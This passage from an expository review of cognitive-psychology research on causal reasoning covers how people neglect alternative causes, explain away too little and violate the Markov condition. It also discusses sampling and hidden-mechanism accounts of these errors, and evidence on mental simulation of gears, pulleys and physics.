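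For modus ponens, however, causal power correlated strongly with the students' predictive judgments (0.81) but not significantly with Cummins's ratings (0.39). The number of disabling conditions correlated 0.53 with those ratings and 0.04 with the predictive judgments. Fernbach and Darlow suggest that some people treat modus ponens as a logical problem and look for counterexamples, however unlikely, such as cut brake lines. With only 16 conditionals, though, the difference between 0.39 and 0.53 means little.

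### Is prediction actually easier?

The students in this experiment took an average of 5.88 seconds to answer predictive questions and 6.21 seconds to answer diagnostic ones. Diagnosis took longer when the effect had many alternative causes (6.32 seconds, compared with 6.09 when it had fewer), but the number of alternatives did not significantly affect the speed of prediction. These times suggest that people think about other causes mainly when diagnosing, and that doing so takes a fraction of a second.

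Prediction was therefore faster, which partly supports Tversky and Kahneman. But two experiments in a series on how people reason from causal diagrams and written descriptions found no advantage for prediction.

The direction of reasoning also affects learning. Waldmann and Holyoak (1992) had people learn from the same kinds of cues, described either as possible causes of one effect or as possible effects of one cause. When the cues were causes, people gave less credit to a new one if they already knew another that predicted the effect. There was no such need to discount a new effect, since a disease can produce both a fever and a rash. A theory in which people learn only associations between cues and outcomes predicts no such difference. The discounting of new causes also means that people consider alternative causes when learning how strong a cause is, even though they often forget them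 when using that cause to make a prediction.

### Diagnosis and base rates

The accurate diagnoses in these experiments are surprising, because psychologists have long known that people neglect base rates. The diagnostic formula includes the cause's base rate, which is its prior probability. In a problem from Tversky and Kahneman, 85% of a city's cabs are green and 15% are blue. A witness to an accident says the cab was blue, and tests show that the witness identifies colors correctly 80% of the time. Of 100 cabs, the witness would call 12 of the 15 blue ones and 17 of the 85 green ones blue. The probability that the cab is blue is 12/29, or about 0.41. The median answer was 0.80, which doesn't account for how rare blue cabs are.

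Tevye Krynski and Joshua Tenenbaum (2007) proposed that people go wrong when they can't fit the numbers into a causal model. The usual version of a similar problem, about breast cancer, gives the rate at which healthy women test positive on a mammogram but doesn't explain why they do. In Krynski and Tenenbaum's version, a harmless cyst causes these false positives. People used the base rate correctly more often when they read about the cyst, although the numbers were the same. In terms of Fernbach and Darlow's model, the cyst is an alternative cause, whereas an unexplained error rate doesn't correspond to anything in the network.

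When researchers repeated the test, the causal explanation mainly helped people who were good with numbers.

People don't always look for alternatives when diagnosing, either. Hayes, Hawkins and Newell (2016) let participants choose which information to see in a diagnostic problem, and most didn't seek out information about the alternative hypothesis unless prompted. Fernbach and Darlow's participants judged familiar things like pies and newborn babies, so other causes may have come to mind without a search.

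### Why do people forget other causes?

One explanation is that people predict by imagining how the cause they know about would produce its effect. Imagining a drug passing from a mother to her baby doesn't bring any other cause to mind. To diagnose the mother's addiction from the baby's, a person has to ask what else could have caused the baby's addiction. However, none of these experiments measured what people imagined, and a person who recalled a causal power would give the same answers.

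Another explanation is that people save effort by leaving out causes that usually make little difference. Ignoring alternatives lowers a prediction by $W_a(1-W_c)$, which is small when the main cause is strong. Ignoring them in a diagnosis always gives a probability of 1. For the pies with strong alternatives, the prediction would be 0.60 instead of 0.72, and the diagnosis would be 1 instead of 0.71.

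Fernbach and Rehder found that people paid no more attention to alternative causes when the main cause was weak, even though neglecting them then leads to a larger error. So people don't seem to save effort only when the error would be small. They may have learned from experience a general habit of neglecting alternatives, which they apply even when it leads to large errors.

Fernbach and Rehder's other experiments show when the habit breaks down. In the second, half of the 96 students learned about a specific alternative cause, such as a star's high temperature, but weren't told in the questions whether it was present. The other half learned only that one or more other features could produce the effect. The strength of the alternatives didn't affect predictions in either group. It affected diagnoses only when the alternative was unnamed, so naming it made diagnoses worse. To account for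 a named alternative correctly, students would have had to multiply its power by the probability that it was present.

In the third experiment, 48 students were told that the alternative cause was present, absent or unknown. The main cause had a power of 0.6. The average predictive rating was 17.8 out of 20 when the alternative was present and 12.4 when it was absent. When it was unknown, ratings were slightly but not significantly higher than when it was absent.

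People can therefore include an alternative in a prediction once they know it is there, but they still don't weigh it very accurately. When the alternative was present, the probability of the effect should have been 0.90 for a strong alternative and 0.70 for a weak one. The students' ratings were 18.3 and 17.2, which differ much less than they should.

Both explanations fit these results, because imagining two causes at work is easier than imagining a cause that may or may not be present, and also takes less calculation. But calculation can't be the whole problem, because the students in the first experiment already knew the combined strength of all the alternative causes and still ignored it.

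A third possibility is that people answer a different question than the researchers meant to ask. Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman acknowledge that the practitioners could have estimated the chance of lethargy due to depression and nothing else, but consider this unlikely. The test in which an alternative was mentioned doesn't completely rule out this possibility, because mentioning a cause suggests that people should take it into account. The third experiment is better evidence against it, since the students read that the alternative's state was unknown and still gave it little weight. Asking how many of 100 stars with high density have many planets would leave less room for misreading. Fernbach and Rehder suggest presenting the strengths of the causes as frequencies too, because people often reason better with frequencies than with probabilities.

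### Do people consider every cause in a domain?

Fernbach and Darlow see the neglect of other causes as a challenge to the food-web model of Shafto and colleagues. The model includes every species and every route of infection, even when a question is about only two species, so if people forget the other causes, they aren't using the whole web.

The earlier ratings of diseases can't show whether people consider alternative causes when they make predictions. With the rates that fitted best, an animal whose food is infected has a 0.55 chance of having the disease. If people ignored every other source of the disease, their estimate would be 0.50. Ratings on a seven-point scale would hardly reveal that difference, so the model could fit people's predictions well even if they neglected the alternatives.

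The two sets of results seem to conflict on diagnoses. Fernbach and Darlow's participants took alternatives into account, but Shafto and colleagues found no significant effect of how many other species a predator eats. Fernbach and Rehder's second experiment may partly explain this. Students' diagnoses stopped depending on the strength of a specific alternative cause when it might or might not be present, and a predator's other prey are specific causes that may or may not be infected. This can't be the whole explanation, because in the third experiment diagnoses were still lower when an alternative might be present than when it was absent.

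A defender of the food-web model could reply that people build a smaller network for each question and apply the same Bayesian formula to it. This would fit Wong and colleagues' proposal that people construct models as needed, but the theory would then have to predict which causes people include. A network that contains only the infected prey and its predator gives a reasonable prediction when people reason forward from the prey. But it also makes the prey certain to be infected whenever the predator is, so people would need a larger network to reason back from the predator.

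## Do people's judgments follow the rules of causal models?

People who forget alternative causes misjudge probabilities, but they may still be reasoning from a causal network. A better test is whether they follow the network's rules about which facts should and shouldn't affect a judgment. Many of these rules hold however strong the causes are, so researchers can test them without knowing what probabilities people have in mind.

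### Acting and observing

Finding that a fox is free of a bacterium is a reason to think that the local rabbits are free of it too, but curing the fox is not. In the earlier network of rabbits, water and foxes, the probability that rabbits carry the bacterium starts at 0.25. It falls to about 0.12 if we observe a fox without the bacterium, but stays at 0.25 if we cure the fox. The network represents an action by removing every arrow into the variable it sets, because the variable's usual causes no longer determine its state. The arrows out of the variable remain, so curing the fox still protects the ticks that feed on it.

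Sloman and Lagnado (2005) described a rocket ship in which the movement of part A causes part B to move. They told people that both parts were moving and asked whether A would still be moving if someone prevented B from moving. About 80% said yes, as the rules of causal models require. In two of the paper's six studies, people treated an effect as evidence about its cause when someone had observed the effect, but not when someone had set it. Their answers were less consistent when the question stated the relation only as "if A, then B", without mentioning causes.

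A theory based on association can't explain this difference, because a stationary B goes with a stationary A equally often in both versions of the question. But the causal model of the rocket ship has only one arrow, and the question only requires a yes or no answer. People do worse on harder questions about actions, such as the one about an injected enzyme in Kemp and colleagues' third experiment.

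### Explaining away

When either of two causes can produce an effect, finding one of them should make the other less likely. An infected fox raises the probability that rabbits carry the bacterium from 0.25 to 0.68. If a test then shows that the water is infected too, the probability should fall to

$$\Pr(R \mid F, W) = \frac{0.25 \times 0.8}{0.25 \times 0.8 + 0.75 \times 0.5} \approx 0.35$$

The water could have infected the fox without any help from the rabbits, so the fox is now weaker evidence about them.

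Ali, Chater and Oaksford (2011) tested whether people treat competing causes differently from effects of the same cause. They used pairs of statements such as "if P1 then Q" and "if P2 then Q", where P1 and P2 were either two causes of Q or two symptoms of it. The logical form is the same in both cases, but only the causes compete to explain Q. In both experiments, people's inferences fitted causal networks better than they fitted mental model theory, in which people list the possibilities each statement allows.

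However, people explain away less than they should. Rottman and Hastie's 2014 review of research on causal networks covers studies in which people lowered their estimates too little or not at all. In 2016, they let people learn about three events from a series of examples, and these people still explained away too little. When judgments should have changed, they generally changed in the right direction, but often not by enough.

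Rehder and Waldmann (2017) varied how people learned about two causes of an effect. According to *Rationally uncertain* (Marchant, Puebla and colleagues, 2024), 144 students read a description of the causes, saw 27 examples, or did both. In the network behind the examples, the probability of one cause given the effect is 0.77 when the other cause is absent and 0.35 when it is present. All three groups explained away too little, meaning that the presence of the other cause lowered their estimates less than it should have. The students who saw only examples came closest to the correct pattern, although they were the only ones who hadn't read which variables were the causes. This fits poorly with the view that knowing the causal structure is what enables people to explain away.

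Weak explaining away would be reasonable if people expected the two causes to occur together. Suppose infected water raises the probability of infected rabbits from 0.25 to 0.5. Finding infected water after an infected fox should then lower the probability of infected rabbits only from 0.77 to 0.62, instead of from 0.68 to 0.35. People do seem to have such expectations. Davis and Rehder's *A Process Model of Causal Reasoning* lists eight studies in which people judged one cause more likely when another was present, although they knew nothing about the effect and had no reason to connect the causes.

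### Evidence that should make no difference

In the earlier example of the Markov condition, infected rabbits are no longer evidence about deer once we know whether their shared pond is dirty. Suppose the pond has a 0.5 chance of being dirty, and each species has a 0.8 chance of infection if the pond is dirty and a 0.2 chance if it is clean.

| What we know | Probability that the deer are infected |
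|---|---|
| The rabbits are infected | 0.68 |
| The rabbits are healthy | 0.32 |
| The pond is dirty | 0.80 |
| The pond is dirty and the rabbits are infected | 0.80 |
| The pond is dirty and the rabbits are healthy | 0.80 |

In five experiments by Rehder and Burnett (2005), people learned how the features of invented categories cause one another and then predicted a missing feature. Causal networks generally predicted these inferences quite well. But each additional characteristic feature made people more confident that the missing one was present, even when the Markov condition made the additional feature irrelevant.

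Many later studies have found the same error with common causes and with chains, and it is usually moderate. Rehder and Waldmann found average differences of 0.06 and 0.15 between judgments that should have been equal, and Rottman and Hastie found differences of 0.19 and 0.13. For comparison, in the example above, the correct answer changes by 0.60 depending on whether the pond is dirty.

The error doesn't seem to come from carelessness. Rehder (2014), in *Independence and dependence in human causal reasoning*, found it in five experiments and concluded that such answers sometimes come from careful thought. In a related experiment, people who had to justify their answers made the error more often than people who had to answer quickly.

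People sometimes follow the Markov condition when they shouldn't. In two experiments reported in *Transitive reasoning distorts induction in causal chains*, people saw data in which A made B more likely and B made C more likely, but A and C were unrelated. If the condition held, A would make C more likely. The researchers expected people to infer this, and report that this inference distorted people's judgments. People therefore seem to use the condition to connect the links of a chain, even though they violate it when they predict one variable from several others.

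A similarity theorist can explain the violations simply. An ant with most of its species' characteristic features resembles a typical member, so people expect it to have the remaining feature too. If that is all people do, similarity influences their judgments even in tasks designed to study causal reasoning. The other explanations assume that people reason from a causal model, but not exactly the one the experimenter described.

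### Hidden mechanisms and active objects

Rehder and Burnett proposed that people assume a category has an underlying mechanism that produces its characteristic features. An animal with most of these features seems to be functioning well, which makes the unknown feature more likely. If such a mechanism exists, the animal's other features are evidence about it, so using them isn't a mistake.

People could also suspect a hidden condition that stops several links at once. Suppose a bacterium in a dirty pond infects deer and rabbits with probability 0.9 each, unless the water is too cold for it, which happens one-fifth of the time. Neither species can catch it any other way. If we know only that the pond is dirty, the probability that the deer are infected is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If the rabbits are infected, the water can't be too cold, and the probability rises to 0.90. If the rabbits are healthy,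 the water is probably too cold, and the probability falls to 0.26. Someone who reasons this way violates the Markov condition in the network that leaves out temperature, but follows it in the network they have in mind, which includes temperature.

Park and Sloman (2013), in *Mechanistic beliefs determine adherence to the Markov property in causal reasoning*, tested this idea by changing how the causes worked. In some versions, both causal links used the same mechanism, such as a chemical process, and in others one link was chemical and the other physical, for example. A hidden condition is more likely to stop both links if they work in the same way. In three experiments, people violated the Markov condition more often when the mechanisms were the same. In the third, some pairs of judgments differed by no more than 0.01, while others differed by about 0.20.

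Mayrhofer and Waldmann (2015) proposed that when a causal link fails, people blame whichever object is active. In one of their scenarios, an alien's thoughts cause the same thoughts in several other aliens. If the first alien sends its thoughts and one of the others doesn't receive them, the sender may be at fault, so the rest are less likely to receive them. If the others instead read the first alien's mind, the fault probably lies only with the alien that failed. The causal arrows are the same in both versions, but as predicted, people's violations of the rules depended on which alien was active.

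### Doubting the experimenter's model

People may also be unsure whether the causal relations they have just read about are real. Marchant, Quillien and Chaigneau (2023), in *Uncertainty can explain apparent mistakes in causal reasoning*, suggested this explanation, and Marchant and Puebla's later paper tests it on Rehder and Waldmann's data. In the theory, a person considers two possibilities. Either the experimenter's model $H$ is right, or there are no causal links at all ($H'$) and each variable is present half the time. The person's answer is a weighted average:

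$$\Pr(X \mid Y,Z) = \Pr(X \mid Y,Z,H)\Pr(H \mid Y,Z) + \Pr(X \mid Y,Z,H')\Pr(H' \mid Y,Z)$$

Consider a person who reads about the pond and is 80% sure that the description is true. If they then learn that the pond is dirty and the rabbits are infected, as the description leads them to expect, their confidence in it rises to 86%. Their estimate for the deer is then 0.86 × 0.8 + 0.14 × 0.5, or about 0.76. If the pond is dirty but the rabbits are healthy, their confidence falls to 62% and their estimate to 0.68. The rabbits' health would not affect the estimate if the person knew whether the description was true, but it does here because it is evidence about whether the description is true.

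This model came closer to people's average judgments than an exact calculation from the experimenter's network. Its typical error for the common cause, among students who had read only descriptions, was about 6 percentage points, compared with 9 for the exact calculation. But Marchant and colleagues used four adjustable numbers to fit eight kinds of judgment and compared the model only with the exact calculation, so the better fit doesn't show that doubt is the right explanation. Chaigneau, Marchant and Rehder (2026), in *Breaking the chains of independence*, generalize the theory to several possible models and prove that averaging over them disrupts the independence that each model requires. They argue that the resulting violations needn't reflect irrationality or limited mental capacity.

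### Stopping too soon

In the mutation sampler, by contrast, people have the right network but consider too few of its possible states. Davis and Rehder describe a procedure that amounts to the following steps:

1. Start from a state in which everything is present or everything is absent.
2. Choose one variable at random and consider changing it.
3. Divide the probability of the new state by the probability of the current one.
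4. If the result is greater than a random number between 0 and 1, move to the new state. Otherwise, count the current state again.
5. After a small number of states, perhaps a dozen, stop and answer by counting.

The procedure always moves to a more probable state and sometimes moves to a less probable one. In the pond example, a dirty pond with both species infected has a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32. A dirty pond with only the rabbits infected has a probability of 0.08, as does one with only the deer infected, and a dirty pond with neither species infected has a probability of 0.02. A short run might look like this:

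| Step | Pond | Rabbits | Deer | Change considered | Ratio | Random number | Accept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dirty | Infected | Infected | Deer healthy | 0.25 | 0.62 | No |
| 2 | Dirty | Infected | Infected | Rabbits healthy | 0.25 | 0.14 | Yes |
| 3 | Dirty | Healthy | Infected | Deer healthy | 0.25 | 0.09 | Yes |
| 4 | Dirty | Healthy | Healthy | Rabbits infected | 4.00 | 0.51 | Yes |
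| 5 | Dirty | Infected | Healthy | Deer infected | 4.00 | 0.77 | Yes |
| 6 | Dirty | Infected | Infected | Stop | – | – | – |

The rabbits are infected in four of the six states, and the deer are infected in three of those four. The deer are also infected in one of the two states with healthy rabbits. Someone who counted these states would therefore estimate the probability that the deer are infected as 0.75 if the rabbits are infected and 0.50 if the rabbits are healthy, although both probabilities should be 0.80.

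Different random numbers would give different estimates, so Davis and Rehder calculate the average number of visits to each state over all possible runs. If half the runs start with everything present and half with everything absent, runs of four states give an estimate of 0.90 when the rabbits are infected and 0.80 when they are healthy. Runs of 12 states give 0.84 and 0.80, and very long runs give 0.80 for both.

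Each step the sampler takes follows the Markov condition. When the pond is dirty, the ratio for changing the deer from infected to healthy is 0.25 whether or not the rabbits are infected. The sampler violates the condition only because it starts in a state where all the variables agree and stops before that state has lost its influence. This influence also leads it to predict weak explaining away and a correlation between independent causes, because one starting state contains all the causes and the other contains none.

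These states are easy to think of, because each cause and its effect are either both present or both absent. They are also often the most probable states, so starting from them often makes the answers more accurate overall for a given number of samples.

Davis and Rehder compared the sampler with exact calculation in 19 experimental conditions with 690 participants. On a measure that penalizes extra parameters, the sampler fitted better in all 19. It also fitted better in 21 of 25 conditions from studies of category membership. To check which assumptions mattered, they removed them one at a time. Lower numbers mean a better fit:

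| Version | Predicting one variable from others | Judging category membership |
|---|---|---|
| Full mutation sampler | 5,304.7 | 26.9 |
| Any state can come next | 5,333.8 | 40.3 |
| Random starting state | 5,452.0 | 31.6 |
| Exact calculation | 5,506.6 | 37.9 |

The starting state mattered more for predictions, and changing one variable at a time mattered more for category membership. Davis and Rehder designed the sampler partly to explain errors already found in predictions, so its success with category judgments is more impressive than its success with predictions.

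Another possibility is that people understand the network but let some information leak past a variable that should block it. In *Beyond Markov*, Rehder compared this "leaky gate" with a model in which people favor states where everything is present or everything is absent. The second model, a forerunner of the sampler, fit people's inferences better.

### Causes that prevent their effects

Most of these experiments used causes that produce their effects, so the violations could be explained by a simple rule that the more things are present, the more likely the next one is. Preventive causes can test this explanation. Suppose that a dirty pond infects rabbits but prevents frogs from breeding. The states that agree with both links are a dirty pond with infected rabbits and no frogs, and a clean pond with healthy rabbits and frogs. If people start sampling from these states, they should think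 that frogs make infected rabbits less likely, even when they know the pond is dirty, whereas the simple rule predicts that frogs make infected rabbits more likely.

Rehder tested such networks in three experiments published in 2024, using a common cause, a chain and a common effect. As the sampler predicts, violations reversed direction whenever a network mixed productive and preventive causes. They were in the usual direction when every cause was preventive. The supplement, Rehder (2024), *Supplemental Materials for: Extending a Rational Process Model of Causal Reasoning*, reports that the sampler fitted better than exact calculation in all three experiments, with average scores of 115.9 against 124.5, 129.4 against 135.9, and 130.3 against 138.4 (lower scores are better).

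The supplement also shows why mental model theory can't explain most of these errors. The theory assumes that a cause always produces its effect. If the pond is dirty, both species must be infected, so the probability that the deer are infected is 1, whatever people know about the rabbits. For chains, one version of the theory does predict a violation when people reason from the first variable to the last, but not from the last to the first.

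These fits depend on how the causes are assumed to combine. Rehder used a logistic curve because versions based on noisy-or and its preventive counterpart fitted poorly. In the common-cause experiment, the noisy-or version of the exact calculation worked only if people assumed that an effect's background causes had a strength of about 0.24 when the main cause produced the effect and 0.61 when the main cause prevented it. Rehder sees no reason for people to assume this difference about invented materials. But hearing that something prevents an effect may suggest that the effect is otherwise common, since there would be little to prevent if it were rare.

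The reversal counts against the simple rule, but two of the other explanations also predict it. If the pond is dirty and there are frogs, the preventive link has failed. Someone who suspects a hidden condition that stops both links will then expect the other link to fail too, and someone who doubts the whole description will doubt it more. Both should therefore judge infected rabbits to be less likely.

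In 2025, Rehder published a test that separates the explanations better. In the new network, X causes two variables, $Y_A$ and $Y_B$, and each of these affects Z. For example, low interest rates might cause small trade deficits and high retirement savings, which both affect how often workers change jobs. If people know the state of X but not Z, learning the state of $Y_A$ should not change their judgment about $Y_B$.

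All four links were productive for half of the 112 students, while for the other half one of the links into Z was preventive. With the preventive link, X makes Z more likely by one route and less likely by the other, so no state of the four variables agrees with every link. Davis and Rehder had suggested that people have no preferred starting state in such cases. If so, sampling could begin from any state, and the violations should disappear.

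With four productive links, the average violation was 9.6 points on a 100-point scale. With a preventive link, it was 2.5 points, not significantly different from zero. Hidden conditions and doubt about the model don't readily explain this change. The links from X to $Y_A$ and $Y_B$ were the same in both conditions, so a shared disabler should have had the same effect in both. Doubt about the model should also have produced a violation in both, since $Y_A$ is still evidence about whether the description is true.

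The result needs replication, because fewer than 30 students saw each version with a preventive link. The sampler without preferred starting states fitted these students' judgments barely better than the sampler with them (178.3 against 178.6 for one group and 186.3 against 186.6 for the other). Exact calculation fitted slightly better than either. A network with conflicting routes might also lead people to think more carefully about each link, which would reduce violations for a different reason.

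### Can hidden mechanisms explain anything?

A researcher with enough freedom to add hidden variables could explain any violation of a causal model's rules. A hidden condition that helps or stops both links from a common cause to its effects makes the effects rise and fall together, while one that helps one link and stops the other makes them move in opposite directions. If people's judgments show no relation between the effects, the researcher can say that people assumed no hidden variable. Such an explanation has little value if the researcher chooses the hidden variable after seeing the results.

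Park and Sloman's experiments avoid this problem because the description of the mechanisms determined in advance when violations should be larger. The experiment with aliens avoids it too, because participants could tell from the description which alien was active. Rehder and Burnett's general mechanism is harder to test, since people could assume that almost any category has one. A hidden disabler also can't explain all the violations on its own, because people also violate the condition when the common cause is absent. If the pond is clean, for example, there is no infection from it for a disabler to stop.

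The sampler is less flexible, because the same procedure applies to every network and the types of links determine where it starts. But its advocates made an additional assumption about networks with no consistent state, and Rehder suggests that people might instead prefer states with fewer contradictions. The sampler also doesn't represent mechanisms or active objects, so it predicts the same violations for two chemical links as for a chemical link and a physical one, unless people take more samples in one case than the other. Park and Sloman's results therefore need a different explanation, and people may both add hidden conditions and sample too little.

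### Time, variability and imagined alternatives

The sampler also predicts that people will violate the Markov condition more when they have less time, since they can consider fewer states (Kolvoort et al., 2019). *Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure* (2024) reports two experiments that tested this. Under time pressure, people were less accurate and gave answers closer to 50%, but their Markov violations and failures to explain away didn't noticeably change. This is evidence against the sampler as an account of those two errors, unless people don't use extra time to consider more states.

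The sampler does better at explaining why one person gives different answers to equivalent questions. Kolvoort, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Models of Variability in Probabilistic Causal Judgments*, asked participants six kinds of question in each of five subject areas, with four versions of each kind per area. Estimates based on small random samples vary from one version to the next, unlike exact calculations. The best-fitting model was the Bayesian Mutation Sampler, which combines the sample with what the person expected beforehand. For example, if that expectation counts as one case with the effect and one without, finding the effect in three of four sampled states gives an estimate of 4/6, or 0.67, instead of 0.75. This also explains why people's answers tend to be too close to 50%.

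The newest test concerns what would have happened if something had been different. Rehder, Zheng and colleagues, in *Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning* (2026), taught 47 students that hormone A causes hormone B in mice, and that B and C each cause D. The students then saw the hormones of five particular mice and answered questions such as how likely a mouse would have been to have A if it hadn't had B. The paper compares four models:

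- **The counterfactual mutation sampler** starts from the mouse's actual hormones and changes one at a time.
- **The exogenous sampler** first infers hidden facts about the mouse, such as whether each causal link worked, and then samples possible changes to those facts.
- **The extended structural model** infers the same hidden facts but doesn't sample. It takes a weighted average of what is probably true of this mouse and what is true of mice in general.
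- **A baseline model** ignores the actual mouse and answers from the general network.

The extended structural model fitted best for 40% of the students, the exogenous sampler for 29%, the baseline for 21% and the counterfactual mutation sampler for 10%. The first two were almost equally accurate overall, so we can't tell from these judgments whether people sample. But the judgments suggest that when people imagine a different outcome, they keep track of hidden facts about the individual mouse, much as in Kemp and colleagues' earlier model of enzymes and injections. The two best models correlated at about 0.95 with the average counterfactual judgments, but the typical correlation with a single student's judgments was only 0.64.

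## Do people simulate the mechanism in their minds?

Sloman and Lagnado consider causal networks incomplete partly because mechanism, narrative and mental simulation, three hallmarks of causal thinking, involve more than probabilities. In their account, a simulation represents a mechanism as it unfolds over time. When an event has several actors, the simulations combine into a narrative, such as the story a juror might build from trial evidence.

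The idea goes back to Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's simulation heuristic (1982), in which people judge how likely something is by how easily they can imagine it happening. In one of their examples, two travelers get stuck in the same traffic jam and reach the airport 30 minutes after their flights were due to leave. One learns that his flight left on time, and the other that his was delayed and left five minutes ago. Nearly everyone expects the second traveler to be more upset, although both expected to miss their flights and did. It is easier to imagine the second traveler arriving five minutes earlier than the first arriving 30 minutes earlier.

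The heuristic predicts that an inductive argument seems stronger when people can easily imagine how the premise could lead to the conclusion. This could be why the students Medin and colleagues tested found the argument from grain to hawks stronger when its conclusion also mentioned mice. But relevance theory explains the result equally well, and it only requires people to notice that mice link grain to hawks.

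### What counts as a simulation?

Psychologists use the word "simulation" for several processes. Suppose someone knows that infected rabbits pass the infection to a fox with probability 0.6, and then learns that the local rabbits are infected.

People might imagine one particular fox eating one particular rabbit and picture what happens next. This gives them a single outcome and a feeling of how easily it came to mind, but not the number 0.6.

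People might instead sample from a model, in effect considering 20 possible foxes and counting how many become infected. Their estimate would typically be within about 0.1 of 0.6, and they wouldn't need to picture anything. The mutation sampler works roughly this way.

People might instead list the possibilities consistent with what they know. If they take "infected rabbits infect foxes" to rule out a healthy fox, the fox is infected in every remaining possibility, so they will be certain of the conclusion.

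Evidence for one of these processes isn't necessarily evidence for the others.

### Gears, pulleys and glasses of water

The best evidence that people imagine mechanisms comes from problems about simple machines. Schwartz and Black (1996), in *Analog Imagery in Mental Model Reasoning*, showed people a still picture of two touching gears of different sizes, with a mark on each, and asked whether the marks would meet if the gears turned inward. Hegarty, in *Mechanical reasoning by mental simulation*, reports that response times rose in proportion to the angle the gears had to turn.

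If people calculated whether the marks would meet, they wouldn't take longer when the angles were larger. The rims of touching gears move the same distance, so the marks meet if radius times angle is the same for both gears. A mark 90° away on a gear with a radius of 2 cm will meet one 60° away on a gear with a radius of 3 cm, because 2 × 90 = 3 × 60. Checking that 2 × 120 = 3 × 80 takes no longer, but imagining the gears turning further does. People trained to imagine the gears turning showed the same pattern of times as people without training. The pattern disappeared when people learned an analytic method or saw a schematic diagram instead of a realistic picture.

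People seem to work out a mechanism's motion one part at a time, starting from the cause, rather than picturing all the parts moving together. In a pulley system, all the pulleys turn at once when someone pulls the rope. But Hegarty found that people took longer to work out which way the middle pulley turns than the upper one, and longer still for the lower one. They looked at the pulley in the question and the parts before it in the causal chain, but not at the parts after it. Hegarty and Sims (1994) found that people with low spatial ability made more errors when they had to work through more parts.

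In another study, remembering a visual pattern interfered with mechanical reasoning more than remembering words did. This suggests that people represent the machine spatially and don't just recite rules about it.

Lombrozo's *Learning by Thinking in Science and in Everyday Life* describes a 1999 study by Schwartz and Black. They asked people to imagine a narrow glass and a wide one, equally tall and filled to the same level, and to say which would have to tilt further before the water poured out. Only 18.8% correctly chose the narrow glass, which is worse than guessing among the three possible answers. But when people closed their eyes and tilted each glass until the imaginary water would pour, all of them tilted the narrow glass further. People who only imagined the movement also did better than those who answered from what they thought they knew.

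The glasses task is strong evidence for simulation because the people who answered wrongly clearly had no correct rule to apply. Their simulation may not have been a visual image, however. Hegarty reports that almost everyone adjusted the tilt after opening their eyes, which they wouldn't have done if they had pictured the angle accurately. People also couldn't do the task lying down with the glass held sideways, so their sense of gravity seems to have been part of the simulation.

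People stop imagining the mechanism once they know a rule. In a chain of gears, neighbors turn in opposite directions, so the first and last turn the same way if the number of gears is odd. Davies (2002) summarizes another study by Schwartz and Black, in which people had to discover this rule for themselves. At first they gestured as they worked through the gears. With practice, they stopped gesturing and answered faster. The same person can therefore reach the same answer by imagining the mechanism at first and by applying a rule later.

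None of these experiments measured argument strength. The problems had correct answers, and the mechanisms were movements that people have often seen. An inductive argument can depend on a mechanism that few people have seen, such as what happens to a bacterium inside a fox.

Fenker, Waldmann and Holyoak (2005) studied a wider range of causes by showing people two words one after the other, such as "spark" and "fire", and asking whether the things they named were causally related. People answered faster when the cause came first. When they were asked only whether the two were associated, the order made no difference. People's knowledge of causes therefore has a direction, and is easier to use in the order in which events happen. But participants could have retrieved the relation from memory without imagining a spark starting a fire.

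In *Causal Mechanisms*, Johnson and Ahn (2017) note that people often rate arguments from cause to effect as stronger than arguments from effect to cause. They see this as indirect support for simulation, because a simulation might run more easily forward than backward. These ratings did measure argument strength, but, like people's neglect of alternative causes, they can also be explained without assuming that people imagine a mechanism.

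### Do people have a physics engine in the head?

People are sometimes unsure of a prediction, which imagining a single outcome can't explain. *Constructing causal stories* (Shin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes models that explain this uncertainty by sampling. For example, Battaglia and colleagues' model (2013) judges whether a tower of blocks will fall by using the kind of physics engine that animates objects in computer games. People can't see exactly where each block is, so the model shifts the blocks slightly at random before each run of the engine. If the tower falls in 14 of 20 runs, the model's judgment is 0.7. If the model used the exact positions, every run would end the same way and the judgment would always be 0 or 1.

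Gerstenberg and colleagues (2017) used a similar model to explain how people judge whether one billiard ball caused another to go through a gate. The model removes the first ball and calculates how likely the second would have been to go through anyway. The researchers also tracked people's eyes and found that they followed the second ball's real path but also looked along the path it would have taken without the collision. This is unusually direct evidence that people consider a particular course of events that never happened.

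Other results count against the idea that people run complete simulations. Ludwin-Peery and colleagues (2020) found that people sometimes judge two physical events together to be more likely than one of them alone. Counting the outcomes of complete simulations can't produce this error. If a ball hits both a red and a blue block in eight of 20 runs, it hits the blue one in at least eight. Bass and colleagues (2022) suggest that people simulate only the objects they consider relevant, so a question about both blocks can prompt a different simulation from a question about one. Their model of partial simulation fitted people's answers well.

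People may also skip the simulation when they can see the answer without it. If a wall completely separates a ball from a target, they don't need to imagine the ball's path to know that it won't reach the target. Smith and colleagues (2013), who generally favor simulation, found some scenes in which people's predictions fit this kind of reasoning better than simulation.

Shin and colleagues tested whether people build a causal model of what they see or learn a direct connection between visible features and outcomes. In three experiments, the causal account better fitted people's memories, predictions and generalizations to new situations. People tended to forget or misremember details that hadn't mattered for their goal, and were then unsure what would happen when those details became important. This supports the idea that people make predictions from a simplified causal story rather than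 a full physical simulation. The participants watched scenes, so the experiments don't show that people construct such stories when they read a premise such as "rabbits have an enzyme."

### What does knowing the mechanism add?

Knowing a mechanism changes people's judgments, whether or not they imagine it at work. Johnson and Ahn describe a medical study in which duct tape removed warts in 85% of cases, compared with 60% for conventional freezing. Many people would still doubt that tape can cure a wart. They would be more willing to believe it after hearing the researchers' explanation that the tape irritates the skin, which triggers an immune response that kills the virus.

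Woo-kyoung Ahn and colleagues (1995) tested whether an explanation like this only makes people expect a stronger correlation. They used statements about a man called John who had a traffic accident. One group rated how strong a correlation was implied by statements such as "John does not know how to drive." A second group read either that statement or an equally strong statistical one, such as that John is much more likely than other people to have an accident. People in the second group were more inclined to blame John for the accident when they read about the mechanism. The statistical statement may also have seemed a poor explanation because it merely repeats that John tends to have accidents.

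Ahn and Jeremy Bailenson (1996) found two further effects that depended on mechanisms. When explaining Kim's traffic accident, for example, people thought nearsightedness and a severe storm together were a more likely explanation than either alone, although two things can't be more probable together than either is alone. But once they had accepted nearsightedness as the explanation, they thought the storm was a less likely one. Johnson and Ahn explain both effects by what people imagine. Slightly poor eyesight and heavy rain fit together in one story, but someone who has already imagined eyesight bad enough to cause a crash doesn't need the storm to explain it. Neither effect appeared when the explanations were only statistical. People were rating explanations for an event they knew had happened, so their ratings don't measure argument strength.

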